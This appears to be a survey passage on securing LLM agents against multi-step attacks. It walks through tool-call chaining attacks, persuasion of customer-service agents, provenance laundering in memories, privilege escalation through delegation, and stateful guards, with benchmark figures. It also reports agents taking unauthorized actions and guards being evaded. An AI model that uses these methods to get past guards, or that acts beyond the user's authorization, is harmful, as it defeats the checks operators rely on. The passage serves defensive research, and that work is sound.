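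These worked examples include no measurements and no attacker. But someone who understood such a pipeline could presumably supply details that each step would resolve in the applicant's favour.

### Chains of harmless-looking calls

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) is an early systematic study of attackers who deliberately exploit this weakness. In one of its chains, an agent compresses an important document into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later deletes all archives to free disk space. Deleting old archives is often ordinary housekeeping, but here it destroys the document because the first two steps left the only copy in an archive.

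The researchers used LLMs to build the attacks automatically:

1. One LLM plans a chain of two to six tool calls that leads to a harmful result. Every call except the last must look harmless.
2. Another runs each call in the test environment and repairs any that fail, which confirms that the chain works.
3. Another writes a plausible user message for each call except the last. These messages, with the calls and their results, become a ready-made conversation history.
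4. Another continues the conversation with the agent under test. It has up to three messages to obtain the last call, and it adapts each one to the agent's responses.

They produced 483 cases in 66 simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal, for each of the eight models.

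| Model | After the first message | After the third message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |

Magistral-Small's lower rate seems to reflect weaker ability more than caution, since it refused only about 3% of the time. The judge rated fewer than 2% of the attack messages as harmful when it read each one on its own. But GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged those messages, so its ratings aren't independent.

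The chains account for only part of the success rates. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried a single message that asked for the same final result without the earlier steps. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for STAC. The chain and the repeated attempts therefore helped, but many agents would have done the harmful thing anyway. The agents also never chose the early steps, which were already in the conversation when the test began.

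The tests included no action-level guard, so they don't measure how many final calls a guard would have blocked. Li and colleagues tested only defences that change the agent's prompt, and only on GPT-4.1. The most effective defence told the agent to consider the whole conversation before each call, weigh the possible harms and benefits for everyone affected, and refuse if the harms were greater. It lowered the attack success rate after the first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but when the attacker tried again, the rate rose to 80.5% after the second message and 86.7% after the third. The share of refusals fell from 29.8% to 5.8% over the three messages.

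A guard needs the history to recognize a cumulative violation, which is the argument for $g(h, a)$, but an LLM that receives the history may still miss the violation. In every test, the agent's model had the full history in its context and the prompt told it to use that history, yet most attacks succeeded.

### Newer models and added guards

Later studies give no strong reason to think newer models have solved the problem. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) used the same approach with a more persistent attacker, which leads the agent through the whole chain instead of starting from a ready-made history. The attacker has up to 20 turns and rewrites its messages when progress stalls. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the six models.

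| Model | No defence | Safety reminder in the prompt | Llama Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was much better at resisting attempts to persuade it to carry out a whole harmful task. These attempts succeeded 27.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its safeguards work against direct persuasion but fail when the attacker divides the task into harmless-looking calls.

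Here, Llama Guard classified the user's messages and stopped about half of the attacks on GPT-5.1. That is surprising if each message really looks harmless. The repeated rewriting may have made some messages more suspicious. If so, a more careful attacker might do better against this defence.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, reran the STAC cases on newer models without a defence and found lower attack success rates, at 62.73% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 64.39% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones because Xiong and colleagues use a different judge and count any unsafe run as a success, even if the agent does not achieve the attacker's full goal. This broader definition would tend to raise the rate, so the lower figures may indicate that the newer models are somewhat more resistant. But Jiang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 suggest that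 a patient attacker can bring the success rate much of the way back up.

Xiong and colleagues also tested several guards. The average attack success rate across three models was 64.96% without a defence.

| Defence | Average attack success rate on STAC |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.15% |
| TS-Guard | 58.96% |
| LlamaFirewall | 54.45% |
| SafeHarness | 50.01% |
| Safiron | 36.18% |

TS-Guard's result is disappointing because it had separated safe from unsafe uses of identical calls in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's comparison. Using context successfully in one dataset doesn't guarantee protection against a deliberately constructed chain. Safiron did better, but it may interfere more with legitimate work. On a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, Safiron reduced the share of achievable tasks that agents completed safely from 44.52% to 37.20%. The STAC cases include no legitimate tasks, so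 testing on them can't reveal such interference.

The researchers' system, HASTE, uses LLMs to write new attack cases and repeatedly revise the software around the agent. Given only a research paper about the attack, it lowered the average rate to 29.12%. Given some observed attacks as examples, it lowered the rate to 15.76%. But the results varied greatly between repetitions. For Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation was about 27 percentage points in both versions, so a developer could not rely on one run of HASTE to produce a good defence.

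### Pressure over a conversation

A user may also try to gain authority through persistence. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer's customer-service agent with 33 tools, a database and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol plays a customer who wants something the policy explicitly forbids. The customer cannot read the policy and changes tactics whenever the agent refuses.

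In one task, the customer returns a speaker and wants the refund on a new gift card, sent to an outside email address. A new card requires a matching approval in the account's records, and there is none. Over the conversation, the customer seems to gain authority by offering more reasons, including claims that someone has already approved the request, but the records don't change.

These violations are often easier to detect than STAC's because a guard can compare the proposed call with the customer's records. Many are not strictly cumulative, but the benchmark is useful here because the conversation may still lead the agent to ignore the records.

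The agent fails if it calls a forbidden tool or leaves the database in the wrong final state. In tasks with a permitted alternative, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account, the customer eventually gives up and asks for that instead. An agent that refuses this request also fails, so the failure rate includes these refusals as well as successful attacks.

The main comparison used 153 adversarial tasks and six models. Without a defence, failure rates ranged from 28.19% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48.37% for Mistral Large 3. The researchers then added one of two guards. Tool-Guard is deterministic and unrelated to Shi and colleagues' isolated-planning defence of the same name. Policy-Guard uses an LLM that also reads the dialogue.

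| Guard | Mean failure rate | Mean PST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.27% | 54.74% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.91% | 63.30% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.86% | 56.78% |

Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed arguments, the current database and earlier tool results. It cannot use the conversation. For example, if a policy requires the customer to explicitly confirm a return, Tool-Guard can check that the order exists but not whether the customer confirmed.

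Policy-Guard receives the policy, the full conversation, earlier tool results, the proposed call and a checklist for each tool. It does not receive the current database directly, so it can't check a customer's claim against a record the agent hasn't looked up. It also receives the same persuasive messages as the agent, which might mislead both. If its check fails with an error, Policy-Guard allows the call, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judge would block it.

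Both guards examine only calls that would change something, so neither can stop the agent from revealing private information in an ordinary reply. They can suggest a permitted next step after blocking a call, but they can't make the agent take it. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be legitimate requests that the agent left unfinished.

The last column in the table, Paired Selective Trustworthiness (PST), accounts for legitimate work by combining refusals with performance on matching harmless tasks:

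$$\text{PST} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} r_s c_s$$

Here $S$ is the set of adversarial tasks, and $r_s$ is 1 if the agent explicitly refuses the forbidden request and handles the task safely, and 0 otherwise. $c_s$ is the share of matching harmless tasks that the agent completes. Policy-Guard had a slightly lower mean failure rate than Tool-Guard, but Tool-Guard improved PST by about 8.6 points and Policy-Guard by 2.0. A retailer that looked only at failures under attack could easily choose the guard that interferes more with ordinary requests.

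Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested attacks made after the customer had completed an unrelated, legitimate request. Without a defence, the mean failure rate rose from 39.27% to 56.28%. The first request gave the customer no authority for the second, so a correct guard should have treated the attack the same way in both cases.

Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the increase. For two of the models, the average failure rate was 39.9% when the attack was spread over a similar number of turns without the legitimate request, compared with 57.2% when the legitimate request came first. Sending the full policy again before the attack made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the effect to trust built up by the first task, which is plausible, but the tests don't establish why the agents' behaviour changed.

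### A tool that behaves well until the decisive call

The history can also contain evidence about the tool itself. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that behave plausibly while an agent tries them out, then cause harm when a later call meets a hidden condition. The tool's name and definition stay the same, so even a trusted identifier would not reveal the change in behavior.

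The TRUST-BENCH benchmark contains 1,970 episodes based on tasks from five existing test suites. Each episode has three trial calls and one proposed final call, which the guard must allow or reject. In one example, a search tool becomes harmful when the final call exports data with cross-checking turned off. A matched safe version of the task keeps cross-checking on and doesn't export the data.

The researchers' guard, VISTA-Guard, turns the trial calls into a structured record. It counts warnings, mismatched results, changed object identifiers and other irregularities, and combines these with features of the proposed call. A language model then gives scores $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ to the labels "low risk" and "high risk". These determine the risk score

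$$r(x) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{high}}}}{e^{s_{\text{low}}} + e^{s_{\text{high}}}}$$

where $x$ is the combined record. VISTA-Guard rejects the call if $r(x)$ reaches a threshold that the researchers set using only the training data. The best version, based on Mistral-7B, accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones.

In one experiment, Yan and colleagues came close to measuring the difference between $g(a)$ and $g(h, a)$ by training the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, on different parts of the evidence.

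| Evidence | Malicious calls accepted | Safe calls rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Trial calls only | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| Both | 4.6% | 18.8% |

When shown only the final call, the guard caught almost all malicious calls, but only by rejecting nearly everything. Adding the history reduced the share of safe calls it rejected from 89.0% to 18.8% without a meaningful change in missed attacks. This is the expected trade-off, but it isn't a pure test because the safe and malicious calls can have different arguments, as in the search example. A better guard might have found more of those differences without the history.

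GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, accepted 22.2% of malicious calls and rejected 80.4% of safe ones even when it had the full history. VISTA-Guard, which was trained on examples of this particular attack, accepted 2.4% of malicious calls on tasks with unfamiliar tools, but still rejected 25.5% of safe ones.

TRUST-BENCH is also an artificial setting, with exactly three trial calls and an attacker that cannot adapt to the guard. Its malicious tools sometimes show faults during the trials. In one example, two of the three trial calls returned a mismatched checksum, and VISTA-Guard relied on those warnings to reject the final call. A tool that gave three flawless responses would leave no such evidence.

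## Untrusted text that gains authority as agents pass it on

A guard that has the full history of a task can still misjudge a call if the history no longer shows who wrote each part. Suppose a retailer's agent, while tracking a delivery, reads a note that a stranger wrote on the parcel record. The host can trace this text to provider B. But if another model later receives it as a request from the user, that model may follow an instruction it would otherwise have ignored, and a guard may treat the text as proof that the user authorized the call.

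### Where the record of origin disappears

Suppose the retailer divides the work between two agents. One talks to customers and tracks parcels, and the other pays refunds. The stranger claims in the note that the customer is owed $90.

| Stage | What happens to the note | What the history shows about its origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The host gives the note to the first agent as a tool result | Provider B returned it |
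| Summarizing or storing | The first agent saves a memory that the customer is owed $90 | Nothing, if the host stores only the text |
| Delegating | The first agent asks the refund agent to pay, and the host delivers this message in the user's role | The user appears to have written it |
| Acting | The refund agent calls provider A's refund tool | The user appears to have asked for the refund |

The text's origin can be lost at either of the two middle stages, when a model omits it from the summary or when the host mislabels it during delegation. At the last stage, the guard finds the right tool, an amount below the $100 limit and what appears to be a user message asking for the payment, so it has no obvious reason to block the payment.

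*From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends recording the source of each argument value as well as the tool, because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted text. Here, such a record would help by tracing the $90 to the parcel note.

### Memories that look like the user's own

Many agents use an LLM to condense what happened into short memories, which they retrieve in later tasks, instead of keeping complete transcripts. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied how this can make outside text look like the user's own history. The condensed version may lose the suspicious wording that a filter would look for, but it can still prompt the same action.

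In their tests, an agent read outside content during one task, and an LLM wrote a memory of it. In a second task, the agent retrieved the memory and could take a high-risk action that the user had not authorized. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, the attack success rate was 93.3% on synthetic cases and 49.0% on cases adapted from AgentDojo. A content filter lowered the rate on the synthetic cases to 20.0% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. It made no difference on a set of cases with more indirect attacks.

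Even where few attacks succeeded, the models usually left out where the malicious content came from. On the AgentDojo cases, they presented between 95.8% and 100% of it as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The six models that wrote memories were fairly small, dated from 2024 or earlier, and were not instructed to track sources. Current models may do better, but a guard shouldn't rely on a memory's wording to establish who wrote it.

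As a defence, the researchers propose the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which stores the origin in fields that the model cannot write. Let $q$ be a claim in a memory $m$, such as a recipient or an account number, and let $\text{supp}(q)$ be the observations that support it. The authority of the claim must satisfy

$$\text{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

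A claim therefore has no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the platform has recorded a confirmation for the same user, target, kind of action and scope.

Before a tool call runs, PPMF matches its arguments to memories and compares the authority of those memories with the risk of the call. Outside text can support reading, but purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need a user's confirmation. So the retailer's agent could use the stored $90 claim as a reason to look into the order, but not as permission to pay.

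No unauthorized high-risk action passed PPMF in the tests, and legitimate actions with a recorded confirmation still ran. This result depends on the platform labelling every source correctly. It also doesn't cover attackers who trick a real user into confirming.

A summary can mislead a guard without containing a false statement. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measures how monitors' decisions change when a claim is passed on without information about whether anyone has verified it. The parcel note could cause this problem if a summary kept the $90 but omitted that nobody had checked it.

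### When a tool result becomes a user message

Developers train models to give more weight to instructions from the system and the user than to text in tool results. This ordering, called an instruction hierarchy, helps an agent ignore instructions in an email or a web page. It works only if the host labels each piece of text with the right role.

Delegation often breaks this condition. An agent may split a task among sub-agents, which may delegate further. Authority then passes through a chain of non-human parties, each open to attack (*Bounded Agents*, 2026). The host commonly presents a delegated task to the sub-agent as a user message, although another agent wrote it.

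He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call the result instruction privilege escalation. They distinguish three levels:

$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

The last level covers system prompts and other instructions that the host places above ordinary user messages. Let $P(c)$ be the level at which some content $c$ first reaches the agent, and $P_k(c)$ the level at which the host presents it after rebuilding the context $k$ times. Escalation has occurred when

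$$P_k(c) > P(c)$$

In this attack, the host gives untrusted text a real user or system role, so a model can respect the instruction hierarchy and still follow the attacker. In ordinary prompt injection, the text stays at the tool level and the attacker hopes that the model obeys it anyway. Other attacks make a tool result imitate a user message.

The researchers tested six coding agents on 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a secret or deleting a database. All the malicious content began in files that the agent read through a tool. For comparison, the researchers also tried three known attacks that left the content at the tool level. Each attack had up to 10 attempts per objective. The table shows the results without a guard, and its last column gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

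| Coding agent and model | Objectives reached by the best tool-level attack | Objectives reached through the user level | Success per attempt through the user level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
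| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer an action-level guard in which an LLM reviews each proposed action. With this guard on, the tool-level attacks never succeeded, but the escalated attacks again reached all 13 objectives on all three products. The escalated attacks succeeded in 37.1% of attempts on Claude Code, 100% on Codex and 59.1% on Qwen Code.

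The guards sometimes recognized the danger. In one Codex test, the reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it because it treated the action as explicitly approved by the user. Making the reviewer better at recognizing harmful actions would not correct this error about approval.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the role label by itself. The researchers adapted the escalated attacks to the different products, while the comparison attacks followed published designs. A sub-agent also starts with a new context, without the warning signs the main agent may have noticed. In a closer comparison, Codex refused a harmful request it had read in a file, but its sub-agent carried out the same request after receiving it as a user message. Even there, only the main agent had inspected the code.

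Text can gain a higher role without delegation. Some hosts let an agent save a long-term goal or schedule a task, and later return the saved text to the agent as a user message. He, Chen and colleagues tested four such combinations of product and feature, and the attacks achieved all 13 objectives in each. Text can also reach the system level if it becomes part of a custom sub-agent's configuration. When this text openly described the harmful action, the attacks succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective, product and permission setting, and Claude Code refused every time. When the text did not openly describe the action, the attacks succeeded in all 117.

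The study did not test a fix. An obvious fix is for the host to label a delegated message as written by an agent and keep a link to the text it came from. The label alone would not be enough, because it would not show the guard that the agent was repeating a stranger's note.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the privileged agent

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an earlier design that is meant to keep trusted and untrusted text from mixing. It splits an agent in two. A trusted agent receives the user's request and has full access to the tools, while an untrusted agent reads outside text and has few or no permissions.

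When a tool returns untrusted text, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) stores it in a table and gives the trusted agent only a placeholder, called a data ID. The trusted agent can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the text behind it. To get a summary or a particular fact, it sends the placeholder to the untrusted agent, whose answer also comes back as a placeholder. PFI labels that answer with every source of untrusted data the untrusted agent received, without determining which text influenced the answer.

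PFI alerts the user before untrusted data enters a privileged call or the final answer, and before the trusted agent treats such data as an instruction. If the retailer's agent tried to use the $90 from the parcel note in a refund, the alert would show the value, its source and the call that would use it.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks affected 81.44% of tasks without a defence and none with PFI. But an attack counted as stopped whenever PFI raised an alert, even though a user might approve the flagged action. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call.

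In a comparison on the same benchmark, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.44% to 61.86%. Most of the failures came from models using placeholders incorrectly or asking the untrusted agent poor questions. Tasks took about 63% longer and used about 91% more tokens. On a second benchmark of operating system commands, both time and token use more than tripled. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might handle the placeholders better.

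Later designs extend this idea beyond a single agent and task. PPMF keeps the record of where text came from when an agent stores it for later use, and SEAgent tracks information as it passes between agents.

### SEAgent and the multi-agent confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get another agent to use it on its behalf. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a third-party search agent and a trusted agent that controlled a door lock. The search agent could not use the unlocking tool, but it sent a message that led the trusted agent to use it. This is a confused deputy problem, with the trusted agent in the role of the compiler. A harmless search agent could pass on the same request after reading a malicious web page.

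Their formal model treats a message between agents as an action, just like a tool call. An agent $a$ with context $c_a$ receives a set of events $E_a$, such as a user's query or a tool result. It returns a set of actions $T_a$ and a reply $r_a$:

$$(T_a, r_a) = \text{agent}_a(c_a, E_a)$$

Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of actions needed to answer the user's query $q$. Privilege escalation occurs when an agent takes an action $\tau \in T_a$ that is not in $T_q$. Under this definition, the search agent has already exceeded its authority when it sends the message. But nobody knows $T_q$ in advance, so a guard can't directly check whether an action falls outside it.

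SEAgent, the researchers' guard, instead looks for risky paths in a graph of information flow. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and each call, result or message adds an arrow. In the door example, the path runs from the search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool.

The rules refer to attributes of the nodes, a method known as attribute-based access control. Each tool has five attributes:

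- the kind of object it acts on (local, external or physical)
- the kind of action (read, write or execute)
- its sensitivity (low, moderate or high)
- the integrity of its results (trusted or unfiltered)
- their privacy (general or personal)

In SEAgent, agents have only an integrity label, while databases have labels for integrity and privacy. One rule denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low, however many agents lie between them. It blocks the unlocking call without examining the wording of the messages. SEAgent checks its rules from most to least specific, applies the first that matches, and allows the call if none does.

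SEAgent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0%. It also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The researchers used API-Bank, whose tasks require one or more tools, to measure performance on ordinary tasks.

| Tools needed | Correct calls without a defence | Correct calls with SEAgent | Harmless tasks flagged by SEAgent | Time without a defence | Time with SEAgent |
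| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% | 10.80 s | 9.00 s |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% | 10.43 s | 11.16 s |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% | 15.54 s | 12.79 s |

These tests left out SEAgent's memory. With its memory and the original conversations, SEAgent used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent and took 5.79 seconds on one-tool tasks, compared with 1.83 seconds for the undefended agent.

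Both false alarms occurred when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that an operator could avoid them by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would be risky, because anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles and SEAgent would then treat text planted there as trusted.

There is much less evidence for systems with several agents. The confused deputy result is a case study without a success rate. The researchers also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with multiple agents, where the rule check took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. But they did not label the simulated tools or enforce the rules in those tasks, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

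### Losing the user's limits without an attacker

Ji and colleagues assume that agents do not exceed their authority unless hostile input prompts them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MASDRIFT* that ordinary delegation can also cause unauthorized actions. As agents pass a task along, they may keep the goal but omit a restriction, such as an instruction to wait for approval.

The benchmark contains 600 harmless office tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the agent has to prepare something but needs the user's approval for certain actions. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has a tool that can fax it. The table gives averages over five models run without a guard.

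| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Agents of equal rank that pass tasks to one another | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors that assign work to other agents | 97.1% | 11.7% |

With one level of supervisors, 2.7% of tasks included an unauthorized action, and with three levels 19.8% did. The extra levels gave more agents the chance to act on instructions that had already lost their restrictions. They did not consistently cause more restrictions to be lost, and more than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, whatever the depth.

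This weakness can be harder to notice when the model is cautious. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, a restriction was weakened or missing in 44.7% of runs, but supervised teams took an unauthorized action in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, teams took an unauthorized action in 24.9% of tasks, compared with an average of about 9.4% for teams made up only of Nano. A developer who tested either model on its own would therefore underestimate the risk of combining them.

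Security engineers have a long-standing rule for delegation, which is that it may copy or narrow authority but never widen it. *Delegation Without Trust* includes this rule among its security goals. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies it to the purpose of a task, the data and operations it covers, where data may go and how many further handoffs an agent may make. If $P_0$ is the user's original policy and $P_k$ is the policy after $k$ handoffs, the rule requires

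$$P_k \sqsubseteq \cdots \sqsubseteq P_1 \sqsubseteq P_0$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "permits no more than".

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested two guards based on this rule. In both, a separate agent reads the user's original request and the list of tools, then writes the policy $P_0$. For each tool, the policy states the permitted scope and whether an agent may use it now, only after approval, or never. The first guard, Source, keeps $P_0$ outside the team and checks every call against it. The second, Chain, passes the policy along with the task. Each agent may narrow the policy for the next, and the guard checks calls against $P_k$.

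| Result across six model configurations | Source | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized actions | Fewer in every configuration | None |
| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Largest change in task completion | 4.5 percentage points | 36.3 percentage points |
| Additional tokens | 6.6% to 19.3% | 16.2% to 42.0% |

Chain followed the rule and still made many tasks impossible, because agents removed permissions that later steps needed. The rule limits the authority an agent can receive but doesn't ensure the agent receives enough. The results are a good reason not to let these models narrow a policy at every handoff, but they are not evidence against the rule, which Source also follows because no handoff can change $P_0$.

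Source probably looks somewhat better in these tests than it would in use. The researchers automatically approved every request for confirmation and did not count the approved actions as violations. A real user would have to read those requests and refuse the wrong ones. The tests also contained no attacks. To resist an attacker, the host would need to save the original request when the user submits it. If Source took its policy from the first user message in a sub-agent's context, it could treat delegated text as the user's own words.

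A correct policy can still be too broad to stop the parcel note. If the customer asks only where her parcel is, Source can block any refund. But if she asks the agent to pay whatever she is owed, the policy has to permit refunds. The false $90 claim then fits within both her request and the retailer's limit, so the guard can't detect the problem without information about where the figure came from.

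### Labels that survive paraphrase

In ordinary software, engineers can follow a value through the instructions that copy or change it. An LLM offers no such clear path, because any part of its context may influence any part of its output. The cautious solution is to give an output $y$ the lowest trust level of anything in the context $C$:

$$\text{trust}(y) = \min_{x \in C} \text{trust}(x)$$

This label survives paraphrase because it does not depend on the wording. But once the retailer's agent has read the parcel note, everything it writes from that context is labeled untrusted, including an accurate summary of the customer's request. A strict guard would then block every refund the agent passed on, or ask a person about each one. SEAgent raised false alarms after Wikipedia lookups for a similar reason.

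Asking the model which source it used would let the agent do more work, but the model could be wrong, and the untrusted text could influence its answer. PPMF instead matches arguments to their sources, which is more precise and doesn't rely on an LLM, but it can miss text that affects whether the agent acts at all. For example, the note might lead the agent to pay a refund while the order number and amount both come from the retailer's database. PPMF would still require a person to confirm the payment.

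A host can avoid paraphrasing stored text. SEAgent's memory keeps past queries and tool results in their original form, and an LLM only selects which ones to retrieve. SEAgent then restores their connections in the graph. This doesn't solve the problem for delegation, where one agent usually has to write a new message for another.

The retailer could reduce the text it needs to label by giving parcel tracking to a separate agent that may return only a status from a fixed list, such as "delivered" or "delayed". This would keep the wording of a stranger's note from reaching the refund agent, but it would also block a courier's honest report that the lamp had arrived broken.

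## Guards that keep a record of the session

A guard needs session state, its own record of earlier events, to catch the fourth $90 refund. The model's context is a poor substitute because a summary in it may omit a refund and an attacker may have written part of it.

### What the guard has to record

The policy determines what belongs in the record. For the retailer, it might contain the following:

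| Record | Example | Violation it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data already exposed | The agent has read a customer's address | An email that sends the address to an outsider |
| Permissions already used | The agent has looked up customers, exported a list and sent email | A combination of permissions that the task doesn't need |
| Approvals | A manager approved one $150 refund on one order | A second refund under the same approval |
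| Refused attempts | The guard has blocked three refunds to one customer | Repeated attempts to find a version that passes |
| Totals | The customer has received $270 in refunds | A refund that takes the total above $300 |
| Flows between tools | A spreadsheet contains rows from the customer database | Sending the spreadsheet to someone who may receive only totals |

A list of exposed data can't replace the record of flows. If the agent copies customer rows into a file with an ordinary name, the guard needs the record to trace the file's contents back to those rows.

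### The update-and-check loop

The guard repeats the same steps for every call:

1. It receives the call, the tool's trusted identifier and the current state.
2. It works out what the state would be if the call ran.
3. It compares that state with the policy, then allows, blocks or escalates the call.
4. If it allows the call, it reserves any amount the call will spend before the host dispatches it. If it blocks the call, it records a refused attempt.
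5. When the provider responds, the guard replaces the reservation with what actually happened.

Here is the loop under the retailer's limits of $100 for one refund and $300 for one customer:

| Proposed refund | Total before | Total if it runs | Decision | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $90 | $0 | $90 | Allow | $90 paid |
| $90 | $90 | $180 | Allow | $180 paid |
| $90 | $180 | $270 | Allow | $270 paid |
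| $90 | $270 | $360 | Block | $270 paid, 1 refused attempt |
| $30 | $270 | $300 | Allow | $300 paid, 1 refused attempt |

The fourth refund leaves the total unchanged because no money moved. The customer can therefore still receive $30.

The reservation matters when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose the total is $180 and two $90 refund requests arrive together. If the guard checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $270, and the retailer pays $360 in total. The guard must check the total and reserve the amount in one uninterrupted operation. If the provider then fails to respond, the guard should keep the reservation until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

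The policy limits refunds per customer, so the total has to carry over when the customer closes the chat and opens another, which makes "session state" a slightly misleading name for it. The guard could store the total under the customer's account or read it from the retailer's payment records.

### Four session features in NEXUS

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same guard with and without a session record. The guard, also called NEXUS, reads a plan that lists each proposed call with its arguments, required permissions, side effects, sensitivity and estimated cost. It applies nine fixed rules, searches the arguments for items such as passwords, and calculates a risk score with a small statistical model. It can then allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or return it for revision.

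The session record adds four features: the sensitive items exposed so far, the permissions accumulated, the number of repeated unsafe attempts and the total cost. For example, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarizes it and then sends the contents to an outside address. NEXUS uses the record to connect the last call to the file read two turns earlier, and asks the user to confirm. Without the record, it treats the call as an ordinary network request.

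NEXUS was tested on 120 sessions, 95 of which contained a critical turn that the guard should flag. Those 95 sessions covered data theft over several steps, growing privileges, gradual access to sensitive data and repeated unsafe attempts. NEXUS flagged all 95 critical turns with the session record and none without it. It raised no false alarms on the 25 legitimate sessions, with or without the record.

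However, the researchers wrote all the sessions themselves and did not test records of agents in ordinary use. The score of 0 out of 95 is largely due to how they wrote the critical turns, since no single turn contained the whole unsafe pattern. The unsafe sessions also closely match the features in the record, so 95 out of 95 mainly confirms that the features work as designed. Even if the 25 legitimate sessions were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 14%.

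The researchers also wrote 200 test plans without matching the vocabulary of their rules, and NEXUS blocked or questioned 16 of the 35 safe ones. This test did not cover the session features, but real sessions could cause similar problems.

The four features take little computation to maintain, and NEXUS took a median of about 0.2 milliseconds to check a plan. But NEXUS sends calls flagged using its session record to the user for confirmation, so detecting a violation doesn't necessarily prevent it.

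### Access to the history is not enough

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He et al., 2026) tests whether guards can work out the relevant state from a longer business workflow. It pairs each of 100 risky workflows with a harmless version that ends in the same call. In one pair, an agent publishes a promotional update to a product page. The policy requires prior approval, which is present only in the harmless version.

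The pairing prevents a guard from scoring well by memorizing which final calls look dangerous. When sessions are poorly matched, a guard can use much cruder shortcuts. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that in CoSafe, an existing dataset of conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison session has one. A detector could therefore score perfectly on CoSafe just by counting messages.

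#### The metrics

Cong and colleagues first compare two evaluators on the same risky calls. One receives only the final call and the policy. The other, an LLM they call the state-dependent auditor, also receives the user's request, the earlier steps and context such as approval records. It has to write out the policy-relevant state before it judges the call. If $D_{\text{action}}$ and $D_{\text{state}}$ are the shares of violations the two evaluators detect, the State-Reconstruction Gain is

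$$\text{SRG} = D_{\text{state}} - D_{\text{action}}$$

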